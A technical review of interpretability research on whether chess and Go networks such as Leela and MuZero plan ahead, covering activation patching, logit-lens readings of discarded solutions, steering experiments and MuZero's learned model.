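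This is some evidence for calculation. If the network had learned each combination separately, we would not particularly expect one component to handle both the 3rd and 5th moves. But the head's trigger is itself a rather specific pattern, a capture followed by a move elsewhere, and no single head had a strong effect in three-move puzzles of types 122 and 123. Cruz also reports that the hypothesis fails for type 12334, and could not identify the squares between which the head moves information in two of the seven-move types.

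The network also handles mating lines differently from others. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and another head in the same layer, L12H17, matters more when it doesn't. L12H17 has little effect in three-move puzzles, but in type 11231 it matters more than L12H12. A hand-written search extends a mating line by the same steps as any other line. Leela's use of partly separate heads for the two cases looks more like specialised knowledge, though a learned procedure could well have specialised parts.

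### Two lines at once

To test whether the network compares alternative lines, Cruz needed positions where it gives substantial probability to two first moves, each with its own clear continuation. The network had to give each first move a probability of at least 30%, and in each line it had to give at least 70% to one reply and at least 70% to one follow-up. The two first moves and the two follow-ups had to land on four different squares, and one of the lines had to be the principal variation. Cruz excluded puzzles whose principal variation ends in mate, because the network behaves differently when a quick mate is likely. This left 609 puzzles out of more than four million from Lichess.

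For the two lines, A and B, patching the target of B's first move consistently raised the log odds of A's first move, and vice versa. This is unsurprising, since the probabilities must add up to 1. More interestingly, patching the target of B's *third* move often raised the log odds of A's *first* move too. The network was therefore using information about the continuation of a line it might not play.

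The size of such an effect can be misleading, because the final softmax makes moves compete even if no earlier part of the network compares the lines. Suppose the network gives 45% to each line's first move and 10% to all other moves combined. If damage to B's continuation lowers the raw score of B's first move by 1 and changes nothing else, the probability of A's first move rises to about 63% and its log odds rise by 0.73. Cruz's ablations fit this account. In the 609 puzzles, L12H12 carried information from each line's 3rd move to the same line's first move, but no significant information between the lines.

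*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar separation in BT4, a larger Leela network. The researchers approximated the network's layers with components that break each computation into features, many of which a person can interpret. For each of the two most probable moves in a position, they collected the 100 features that most influenced the move's probability. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7% of all the features in either set. The overlap was under 2% in positions where the network gave one move a clearly higher probability. Some of this separation follows from the network's design, because it scores each move from the vectors of the squares where the move starts and ends.

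Separate processing doesn't count against internal search, because MCTS also evaluates its branches separately and then compares their values. Cruz's result comes close to two of the three parts of internal search, since the network represents pieces of two lines and the softmax favours one. Nobody has shown the third part, evaluation. The information on B's 3rd-move square might reflect only that a familiar follow-up is available, not how good the resulting position would be. The test is also small and selective. Cruz shows results for four groups of 36 to 111 puzzles each, and the network's two first moves were often less evenly matched than intended. Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines, but acknowledges that the work cannot definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

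### Multi-move patterns

p.b., who writes on the forum LessWrong, argues that all of the original evidence is consistent with stored patterns that span several moves. In the comments under the post by Jenner and colleagues, p.b. describes how a network might learn the knight sacrifice. It first learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. This rule sometimes fails, and training adds exceptions. The sacrifice doesn't work if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4.

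A network with this rule must keep track of h4, because the pattern requires the square to be available, so patching h4 would damage its choice of move just as Jenner and colleagues observed. p.b. distinguishes look-ahead from pattern recognition by how the information about h4 got into the network. A look-ahead procedure would try the rook move and find the bishop's block even if no such block had appeared in training, but a network relying on stored patterns would miss it.

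Jenner replied that the two explanations are ends of a continuous spectrum. A network could learn the sacrifice only for these exact squares, a version that also works in mirror image, or the more general fact that the pawn on h7 cannot safely capture on g6, whatever piece lands there. Further generalisation leads gradually from simple patterns to general algorithms. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle and pointed to the attention heads as mechanisms that many positions share.

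p.b. proposed a thought experiment to separate the views. Train a network to predict both the best move and whether a position contains a forced mate, but remove one type of mate from the examples for the second task. If the network looks ahead, it can follow its own predicted moves to the end and still recognise the mate. If it relies on patterns, it has never connected this one with mate and should fail. Jenner expected success for a narrow type of mate, particularly if the two tasks shared most of the network, and was less sure about a broad one. Even this experiment might not settle their disagreement, since p.b. regards generalisation from shared components as still a form of pattern recognition.

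### Composed problems

In September 2024, p.b. published a test that needed no retraining and compared the network's choice of move with its predicted result. If the network finds the first move of a mating combination by following the line to mate, it should also predict a win, whereas if it finds the move by recognising a pattern, its predicted chance of winning may stay low.

The test used composed problems, which people invent instead of taking from games and usually design to be hard to guess. p.b. collected 193,704 of them from the website of a German association for chess composition. After removing those with invented rules and checking the solutions with the engine Stockfish, p.b. had 54,424. In many of these White is winning anyway and the difficulty lies in finding the fastest mate, which Leela never trained to do. p.b. therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning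 move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten. (A "mate in n" counts only the attacker's turns, so the knight sacrifice is a mate in 2.)

The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems, and overall it solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones. Its predicted probability of winning was around 40% at every depth for the mates it solved, and around 30% for those it failed. Among the solved problems, the prediction fell towards zero as White's material disadvantage grew, although every position was a win for White. p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation cannot account for a substantial part of the network's success.

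Jenner's explanation was that these problems are too hard for the network. In many of them, it may choose the right first move partly by luck, because the move looks natural, without representing why it works. The original experiments used a weak network to filter out such cases. Jenner predicted that on p.b.'s problems the weak network would often give the right move a fair probability, and that Leela would be less confident and often go wrong later in the line. p.b. had considered filtering with a weaker network but expected critics to object that this selects puzzles on which such networks do badly.

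Jenner's explanation fits the small gap between 40% and 30%. A network that had found the win in most of its solved problems should have predicted a much higher chance of winning in them. The explanation also fits the results on the original puzzles, where disabling L12H12 lowered both the predicted chance of winning and the probability of the right move, so the two outputs appear to share some look-ahead there. But if the explanation is right, look-ahead contributes little in difficult, unusual positions, where a general procedure would be most valuable.

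The result on depth is less informative. p.b. reasoned that a searcher should find deeper mates harder, as people do. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tested BT4 on mate puzzles from Lichess. It solved 99.9% of mates in 1, 98.8% of mates in 2, 92.6% of mates in 3, 77.2% of mates in 4 and 58.0% of mates in 5. They required every move of the solution to be right, whereas p.b. scored only the first. Dividing each figure by the one before it gives a rough estimate of first-move accuracy, if the rest of the line is about as hard as an ordinary puzzle of that length. These estimates also fall, from 99% for mates in 2 to 94%, 83% and 75% for mates in 3, 4 and 5, so the decline doesn't come only from having more moves to get right.

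The flat result therefore probably has to do with composed problems. As p.b. suggested, the composer of a short mate has fewer later moves to work with and may make the first one more surprising. A decline with depth does not prove calculation either, because long combinations are also rarer in training data and have more exceptions to learn.

Lin and colleagues describe a failure that is easier to interpret. In one position, White's queen can give mate in 1 by capturing on h7. BT4 gave this move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raised the queen move to 91.7%. Suppressing the feature that registers this pawn had almost the same effect. Any procedure that played the queen move and examined the result would have found mate with or without the pawn. BT4 solves nearly every mate in 1, so this is a rare case, but it shows that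 BT4 doesn't reliably check even one move ahead.

p.b. and Jenner ended closer together than their conclusions suggest. p.b. acknowledged that the results allow for a network that relies mostly on patterns and is occasionally helped by look-ahead, and that a clear answer would require control over the training data or much better tools for examining networks. Jenner objected to the claim that substantial calculation had been ruled out, but thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. They still disagreed about whether there is a distinct point at which an algorithm replaces patterns. p.b. expected a network past that point to discard much of its stored knowledge, and thought that Leela had not reached it. Jenner did not think there was such a point, but guessed that Leela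 would fall short of it if there were.

### Strength without search

Jenner recalls being fairly convinced, before the project began, that any network as strong as Leela's must do something like search. The best-known network of that strength is DeepMind's from 2024, which Ruoss and colleagues trained with 270 million parameters on positions annotated by Stockfish. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, and they first described it as playing at grandmaster level without search. Miłosz and colleagues point out that the same network rated only 2299 in a tournament of chess programs. *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* relays two explanations from the DeepMind paper. People tend to resign lost games, while programs play on and sometimes avoid losing because the network fails to complete the win. Programs may also punish its occasional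 tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

Newer ratings depend just as much on the opponents. Monroe and colleagues compared DeepMind's networks with Leela-CF, a 191-million-parameter Leela network, and anchored their rating scale to the 2299 figure. *CHSM8* (2026) rates DeepMind's networks by their results against Stockfish.

| Network | How it chooses a move | Rating in Monroe and colleagues | Rating in *CHSM8* |
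|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 9 million parameters | Evaluates every legal move | 2044 | 2403 |
| DeepMind, 136 million | Evaluates every legal move | 2257 | 2584 |
| DeepMind, 270 million | Evaluates every legal move | 2299 | 2505 |
| Leela-CF, policy | One forward pass | 2374 | – |
| Leela-CF, value | Evaluates every legal move | 2466 | – |

The ratings of the same DeepMind networks differ by 206 to 359 points between the two scales, and the two larger ones swap ranks. Four of the five entries also use an external search one move deep, in which a program applies the network to each legal move and picks the best result. Only Leela-CF's policy chooses a move in a single forward pass, and it still outperforms the DeepMind networks on the scale of Monroe and colleagues.

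A high rating, even an exact one, is poor evidence of look-ahead, because skill at forced combinations, where look-ahead should matter most, can improve while overall play gets much worse. Miłosz and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of BT4 on puzzles alone. Its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 260 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original.

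External search also still improves play a great deal. The network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* is rated 1,658 when it plays from its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, so any look-ahead it has learned does not replace the search. The gains shrink as the search grows, and the last tenfold increase added 137 points.

### Positions outside the training data

The rival explanations differ most clearly in their predictions for unfamiliar positions. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) controlled the training data of a different network. They trained a transformer of about 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's preferred move, so its targets came from an external search other than MCTS. From the 528 million training positions, they removed about 2.5 million that can arise only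 after a pawn has promoted, such as positions with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour.

The network found the complete solution to 54.7% of puzzles of the excluded kind, compared with 58.8% of familiar ones. Its moves were legal in 99.6% of the unfamiliar positions, although nothing forced it to play legally. It did much worse on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, where 90.2% of its moves were legal but only 13.8% were among Stockfish's ten best. With so many moves available, that may be little better than chance. It was also weaker than search-based engines at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces in the starting position.

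A network that had only memorised exact positions would have failed the first test, and one that ran a general search using the rules of chess would have handled the knights. This network falls between the two, much as Jenner's spectrum would suggest. However, the experiment differs from the one p.b. proposed, because the network already knows the forks and pins that the third queen takes part in, even though a third queen is new to it.

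Go offers a cleaner case because one of its common tactics, the ladder, seems to be purely a matter of calculation. The attacker threatens to capture some stones, the defender extends them by one, and the attacker threatens again, so the stones form a staircase across the board. The defender loses the stones at the edge unless another friendly stone, called a ladder breaker, lies in the path. A beginner can work out the result by playing through the forced moves mentally, though some of those moves may be far from where the ladder started.

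*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) examines how Leela Zero reads ladders. This Go program is a replica of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, and its network likewise learns to predict the results of MCTS. Du made 50 pairs of positions that were identical except for a ladder breaker. Without external search, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a geometric mean probability of 39.7% when there was no breaker and 3.4% when there was one. The network therefore takes account of a stone that would matter only several moves later.

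Du then located this judgement by patching activations from the position with a breaker into the run without one. The network has 40 layers, each with 256 channels, and a channel holds one number for every point on the board. Replacing only channel 118 in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full change in the log probability of the ladder move. The next most important channel produced 15.7%. Information in this network can spread at most two points per layer in each direction, and the judgement formed about as soon as information from the breaker could reach the start of the ladder.

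The network doesn't seem to simulate the ladder move by move. When Du moved a black stone so that the ladder no longer existed, channel 118 hardly changed, although the network's choice of move changed completely. The channel seems to register a stone in a certain direction, whether or not a ladder is heading there. The network has similar indicators for ladders running in the other three directions. It was also much worse at judging ladders that were already longer or shorter than the two starting lengths in the main dataset. Du attributes the trouble with long ladders to their rarity in training, since players almost never play them out.

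Du's study shows how a network trained on search results can predict the outcome of a long forced line without representing the moves in it. The ladder's regular shape permits a geometric shortcut, which is less reliable where training examples are scarce. Few chess combinations are so regular, so Leela's chess network may have fewer such shortcuts. However, Du did not look for representations of future moves, and the network in that study might have them for other tactics.

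Other Go programs fail in a similar way on rare shapes. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes an attack that builds an unusual ring-shaped group of stones, which the program misjudges and loses. The attack works against Leela Zero and several other superhuman programs, all of which use convolutional networks. The original attack also worked against a program the researchers trained with a transformer instead.

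## Why the chess network sometimes finds the right move and plays another

Leela's network sometimes fails a puzzle even though it appears to have seen far enough ahead. Sandmann and colleagues describe puzzles where the right move ranks first at some layer inside the network but no longer does in the final output. They argue that look-ahead works normally in these positions, and that the last layers override its result because of a learned preference for safe play. This explanation is in the current version of their paper, from November 2026. The abstract of the first version, *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025), mentions solutions that the network finds early and then discards, but does not explain them by safe play.

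### Reading a move from every layer

The method behind this finding is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. Each layer of a transformer adds something to a running vector, and an output stage turns that vector into scores after the last layer. The logit lens applies the output stage early. In a language model this takes one multiplication,

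scores after layer k = W · h(k)

where h(k) is the vector after layer k and W is the matrix that normally turns the last vector into a score for every token. The result is roughly what the model would predict if the remaining layers contributed nothing.

Leela's output stage computes scores for moves instead of tokens, and the lens can use it unchanged. The difficulty lies in normalisation, a step that rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread. In most language models each component reads a normalised copy, and the running vector itself stays as it was. Leela's network normalises the running vector, twice in every layer:

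h ← Norm(2.34 · h + attention(h))

h ← Norm(2.34 · h + feed-forward(h))

A vector taken after layer 5 has therefore missed 18 rescalings that normally come before the output stage. To read a vector taken after layer k, Sandmann and colleagues pass it through the remaining layers with the attention and feed-forward terms set to zero. They keep the normalisation steps, with their learned scales but without their learned offsets. (Keeping the offsets changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.) This lens has no trained parameters of its own. Some other versions train a translation from each layer to the final output, which would tend to erase the disagreements that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to study.

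The logit lens has known weaknesses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, warns that middle layers may not organise information in the form the output stage requires, and that the lens gives only correlational evidence. According to *PatchLens* (2026), the lens shows what information is present at a layer, but not whether the model uses it. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes its readings of early layers in language models as hard to trust. In chess, unlike in ordinary text, researchers can check the lens by playing out a layer's preferred moves in games.

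Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament in which the policy read from each layer played 400 games against each of the others. The policy read from the input alone reached 351 Elo, and the one from the first layer (layer 0) reached 609. Strength then rose slowly to 1,082 at layer 10. It reached 1,356 at layer 12, 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network, so the last layer added about 600 points. Bots using the same layers on Lichess showed a similar late rise.

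The readings are thus meaningful, but the middle layers' readings give the moves of a weak player. The ranking of the moves also changes across the layers, rather than one early preference just growing stronger. In a sample of 10,000 positions from chess games played by computers, the spread of probability over the moves stayed about the same from layer to layer, but the order of the moves had little in common with the final order until about layer 12.

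### Forgotten puzzles

A puzzle is forgotten if the right first move is the network's top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. To collect forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues started from the same 900,000 Lichess puzzles as Jenner and colleagues and also filtered them with a weak network, which had to give the right first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply a probability above 70%. They also required Leela's full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% when shown the position where that move is played, so the network can finish these combinations even though it doesn't play the first move. This left 8,648 puzzles.

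In one of them, Black can force mate by capturing on f1 with the queen, which gives check. These are the probabilities that the lens gives, in per cent:

| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1, check (forces mate) | 45.7 | 59.3 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 5.8 |
| Queen takes h2, check | 23.8 | 25.9 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Queen takes g3, check | 15.0 | 8.2 | 2.3 | 11.0 | 0.2 |
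| Queen takes h4 | 13.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Queen to c8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 37.0 |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 |

The network finally prefers a quiet queen move to c8, after which Stockfish evaluates Black as almost five pawns behind. Replacing a forcing move with a quiet one is typical. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and its first move is a check in 76.9% and a capture in 77.9%. The move the network plays instead is quiet in 68.3%. Checkmate ends 45.6% of the puzzles, and about half of those are mates in 2, where the network would need to look ahead only to its own next turn. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks of different sizes, but they looked for the cause only in this one.

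### Look-ahead in puzzles that the network fails

The original look-ahead tests used only puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues repeated them on the forgotten set and found the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. Patching the square where the third move lands does unusual damage in the middle and late layers, fading after layer 11. They count look-ahead as present in a puzzle if this damage exceeds what the same patch does at 95% of random squares. By that standard, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test.

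The head L12H12 again carries information from the 3rd move's target to the 1st move's target. In the example, setting this one attention weight to zero lowers the probability of the queen capture in the final output from 5.8% to 1.0%. The odds fall by a factor of about six, which matches the 1.79 fall in log odds that Sandmann and colleagues report. Although the network already gives the capture a low probability, most of the remaining odds depend on information from the square where Black's next move will land.

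Cutting the entry lowers the right move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles in the forgotten set. In 61.6% of the set's puzzles, cutting it lowers them more than cutting the head's other 4,095 entries together.

Probes also predict the 3rd move, with up to 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved ones. On the forgotten puzzles, the researchers had to supply the correct 1st move because the network does not choose it. Probes on a network with random parameters also do worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap probably comes from the puzzles themselves.

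Much of the override seems to happen at the end of the network. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last layer's attention heads, which leaves only the last feed-forward network to displace it.

The value network's evaluations complicate the claim that Leela solves these puzzles internally. In the starting position of forgotten puzzles, it gives the player a 21.6% chance of winning on average, against 63.0% in solved puzzles, so it misses the win as the policy network does. When applied to the position after each candidate move, it rates the right move above Leela's choice in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, but this measures how well it evaluates positions one move later.

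Sandmann and colleagues explain the value network's low prediction, 21.6%, by what the network would go on to play. Weighting the chance of winning after each move by the policy's probability for that move gives a similar average, 23.0%. More than half of that average comes from the solution, which keeps some probability even though it is not the top choice. However, the value network learned from games played by a search, which finds nearly all of these solutions, so an accurate forecast of such a game would have been much higher. The policy and value networks both read the vectors that leave the last layer, so one late override could keep information about the win from reaching either of them. Another possibility is that the network never fully established that the position was won.

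### A late shift toward safe play

To describe what changes in the last layers, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016. It scores a position on separate terms such as king safety and threats. For a term c and a layer k, they define the layer's preference as

Δc(k) = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where π(m) is the probability that the lens reads for move m at layer k, and the sum runs over all legal moves. Suppose that a layer gives 70% to a check that raises the "own threats" term by 0.4 pawns and 30% to a retreat that lowers it by 0.1. Its preference for own threats is 0.28 − 0.03 = 0.25 pawns.

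They computed these preferences in 10,000 positions from games between engines. In the early and middle layers, the favoured moves tend to create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, they more often protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Lin and colleagues suspect that a similar bias led BT4 to miss a mate in 1, where the network gave too much weight to defending the pawn on g2, but this is a single case.

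A shift that accompanies the forgetting need not cause it, so Sandmann and colleagues tried to reverse it by steering. They changed the vectors after a chosen layer according to

h′ = h + α · n · v

Here v is a direction of length 1 with 768 components, n is the average length of the vectors at that layer, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. To find v, they calculated how a small change in the activations would alter the full network's preference for a term such as "opponent threats". They averaged this gradient over all 64 squares of 10,000 ordinary positions and rescaled it to length 1. They did not use the puzzles to find v. They add the same vector to every square.

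The best setting was α = −0.5 for opponent threats at layer 13, which reduces the weight the network gives to lowering those threats. On 10,000 general puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129 that the network had solved before. To guard against a lucky choice of setting, the researchers selected it on one half of the puzzles and measured it on the other, over 200 random splits. A search over all terms, layers and strengths chose a safety-related term in every split. Steering along random directions did much worse. The same setting also recovered 71.7% of the puzzles in the forgotten set, which had no role in the selection. That figure excludes 53 puzzles that also appear in the general set.

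Steering at layer 2 towards exposing the opponent's king raises the share solved almost as much, to 92.1%, though it loses 186 puzzles. In the 240 forgotten puzzles it recovers, the right move's probability stays close to its usual level through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds arises in the final layer. The gain should have appeared sooner if steering had simply helped the network find better moves, so its late appearance suggests that steering weakens the override.

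### What search would have taught

Leela's network learns to predict visit counts from a search, and that search favors the sacrifices the network rejects. When Sandmann and colleagues reran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put 93.1% of its visits on the right move, which was the most visited in 99.4% of cases. Training on these positions would have pushed the network toward the solution, so rejecting the sacrifices is a mistake even by the standard of its training.

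The policy read from layer 13 is closer to this target than the final output in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of the solved ones. On solved puzzles, its median probability for the right move is 47%, compared with 80% in the final output. Layer 13 ranks the right move first in 76.7% of the 23,601 solved puzzles, so the last layer corrected the top move in about 5,500 of them. In the forgotten set, it moved the right move out of first place in about 3,800 puzzles. The last layer therefore helps more often than it hurts, even on these hard puzzles, and removing it would be a poor fix.

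Sandmann and colleagues think that the positions where the network drops the right move most likely never occurred in training. They suggest that caution works well in the positions the network was trained on, and that the network carries that caution over to positions where it is a mistake. They point to related cases in language models, where late layers can replace a correct answer with one suggested by false examples in the prompt. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) similarly uses the logit lens to trace where a language model suppresses the correct answer when counting characters.

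In actual play, the external search corrects most of these errors. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which the engine plays the right first move, at several limits on the number of positions searched. In the last column, the search takes its move probabilities from layer 13 but its predicted results from the full network.

| Search limit (positions) | Policy from the final output | Policy from layer 13 |
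|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The repair works because the search examines the position after the sacrifice, which the value network evaluates far more accurately. Its average predicted chance of winning rises from 21.6% before the right move to 75.6% after it. In the example, it predicts a win with 99.8% probability after the queen capture and 0.3% after the queen move to c8. One visit is enough to raise the capture's average value far above that of the other moves. The low prior only delays this visit, so the override makes the search take longer to find the solution but doesn't prevent the search from finding it. The search that generates the training target fails on only 49 of the 8,648 puzzles. In most of these, the value network rates even the position after the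 right move as losing.

### Calculation or a taste for forcing moves

These measurements could also be explained by the middle layers landing on the right move by luck, in which case the network forgets nothing. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. A layer that ranked all such moves highly, sound or not, would often have the right one on top, and the definition of a forgotten puzzle counts the right move at any layer before the last. Later layers, which play much better, would then reject the right move along with many unsound ones.

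The early layers of the example fit the sceptic's account. At layer 0, four queen captures share 98% of the probability, and three of them lose. The mating capture already has the highest probability, although a single layer can hardly have calculated the mate. But layer 12 raises the mating capture's probability from 60% to 88% and cuts that of the capture on h2, which is also a check, from 23% to 3%. A general bias towards forcing moves would not treat the two checks so differently. The attention head L12H12 also brings in information about the next turn at this layer.

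In another forgotten puzzle, the solution is a pawn sacrifice with check that wins the queen. Until layer 11, the lens mostly gives the highest probability to an unsound queen capture, and at layer 12 it gives the pawn move only 0.8%. The pawn move rises to 41.9% and takes the lead at layer 13, then drops to 11.2% in the final output as quiet queen moves overtake it. It takes the lead too late for an early preference for checks to be the explanation.

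The best evidence against a simple bias toward forcing moves comes from cutting attention entries and then reading the policy at layer 13. The right move ranks first there in 3,781 forgotten puzzles. Cutting the look-ahead entries in both L12H12 and L13H3, a head that partly backs up L12H12, removes the right move from first place in 32.2% of these puzzles, compared with 8.4% for cutting the strongest other entry in each head. A simple bias toward checks would not explain why the policy at this layer depends so much on the square where the next move will land.

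This is a lower bound, since information can reach the 1st move's target by other routes. Still, 32.2% of 3,781 is about 1,200 puzzles, or 14% of the forgotten set, and some of those would have changed after any cut. The test does not cover more than half of the set, because in those puzzles the right move was no longer on top at layer 13. An attention entry in layer 12 also cannot explain why the right move was on top at layer 5. Patching shows that look-ahead influences the final output in most forgotten puzzles, but it does not show that look-ahead put the right move on top in the earlier layers.

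Some puzzles also count as forgotten by a very small margin. In one, a queen sacrifice that forces mate ends with a probability of 35.99%, while a pawn advance ends with 36.12%. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) applied the logit lens to a network that imitates human players and tracked each move's raw score instead of its rank. A move's rank also depends on how strongly the network suppresses the alternatives, so a change in rank is a less reliable sign of where the network computed something about that move.

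The steering results are open to a similar doubt, because steering toward aggression should help on any puzzle set that rewards it. Steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Together with the 519 gains, these shares imply that about 450 of the 10,000 puzzles were forgotten and about 700 were never solved at any layer. Nearly half of the gains therefore came from puzzles where the lens showed no solution for steering to restore.

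Sandmann and colleagues tested whether their safety terms only identify captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. For each of 31 Stockfish terms, they compared how well a change in the term identifies these move types with how well the term steers the network. The two measures are moderately correlated, at 0.45 when steering is measured by the recovery of forgotten puzzles and 0.37 when it is measured by the best overall share of puzzles solved. The terms for opponent threats, own threats and the opponent's king all steer clearly better than this relation predicts, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation. The term for the player's own king steers only slightly better than predicted. Move type therefore accounts for only part of the effect.

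These controls are good evidence that the last layer overrides look-ahead in some puzzles, but weaker evidence that this explains the whole forgotten set. All the steering scores come from puzzles, where bold moves usually work. Miłosz and colleagues' version of BT4 became better at puzzles and much worse at chess, so a higher puzzle score alone can't show that steering makes the network better at choosing moves. A sharper test would use positions where a tempting sacrifice fails and the quiet move is right. If steering only weakens an unwarranted override, the network should still avoid those sacrifices, but if steering favours forcing moves in general, the network should play them.

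## MuZero's learned model and the search that uses it

Leela's external search can correct the network when it wrongly rejects a sacrifice, because the search uses the rules of chess to generate the position that follows. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced such rules in MuZero's search with a part of the network that learns to predict what follows from an action. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set new records for mean and median score across 57 Atari video games, which it learned from screen images.

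Researchers have since examined what this learned transition model represents, how accurate it is, and how much MuZero's play depends on searching with it.

### Three functions and one loss

The network has three parts, which pass hidden states to one another. A hidden state is an array of numbers that plays the same role as the activations in Leela's network.

s₀ = h(past observations)

(rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

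(pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ)

The representation function h encodes the recent board positions or screen images as a first hidden state, s₀. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f turns any hidden state into move probabilities and a predicted value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position. To evaluate a line of three moves, the program applies h to the current position, then g once for each move in order, and then f to the last hidden state, without setting up a board along the way.

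Training uses recorded games. The program takes a position from time t in a game, encodes it with h, and applies g five times with the five actions that really followed. This is called unrolling the model. It produces six hidden states, for k = 0 to 5, and training compares the predictions from each with the record of what happened k steps later. The loss is

Σ [ Lᵣ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₖ) + Lᵥ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₖ) + Lₚ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₖ) ]

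plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here u is the reward that the program received, z is the target for the value, and π is the distribution of visits from the search that chose the move at that time. In board games, z is the final result and the reward term drops out. In the Atari games, z is the sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's own estimate of what comes after them, with later amounts discounted by a factor of γ = 0.997 per step.

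The policy term is the usual cross-entropy with the search's visit counts, but MuZero applies it to imagined positions as well as real ones. For k = 2, p₂ is trained to match the result of the search that the program ran two moves later, from a position that was not part of h's input. Gradients from the error in p₂ pass back through f, both applications of g, and h, so all three functions are trained together.

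No term in MuZero's loss compares a hidden state with the real next position. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that the hidden state need not match the true state of the environment or contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. In a video game, for example, the model can leave out scenery that doesn't affect the score. Earlier learned models often had to predict every pixel, which used much of their capacity on such details.

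### What remains hand-written

The search is still hand-coded MCTS, with nearly the same scoring rule as AlphaZero's. Each simulation applies g and f once to add one hidden state to the tree. The network predicts the consequences of an action only after the search has selected that action.

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to generate positions, list legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero's search receives the legal moves only for the current position, at the root of the tree. Deeper in the tree it may try illegal moves, though the network soon learns to give very little probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past checkmate. Training treats the end of the game as a state that repeats forever, so the predicted value should stay the same from then on.

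The learned model is good enough for long searches in Go. MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but it matched a search that used the real rules even when both had 10 seconds per move. In the Atari games, longer searches helped much less, and the improvement levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this is because the model is less accurate in Atari.

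### Value equivalence

In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues give a precise account of how a model can differ from the world and still be useful for planning. It rests on the Bellman update, a standard step for estimating how good a policy is:

Tv(s) = average of [ reward + γ · v(next state) ]

The function v assigns a provisional value to every state. The update replaces the value of state s with the reward of one step plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the policy might take in s and the states that might follow. Repeating the update for all states eventually gives the true value of following the policy. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions v, if both give the same update for every policy and function in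 those sets.

Suppose that an agent in state s can choose action a, which earns a reward of 1, or action b, which earns nothing. The discount γ is 0.9, and v gives 10 to state X, 0 to Y and 5 to Z. The real environment and a learned model predict different next states:

| | Real environment | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| After action a | X or Y, with equal probability | Always Z |
| After action b | Always Y | Always X |

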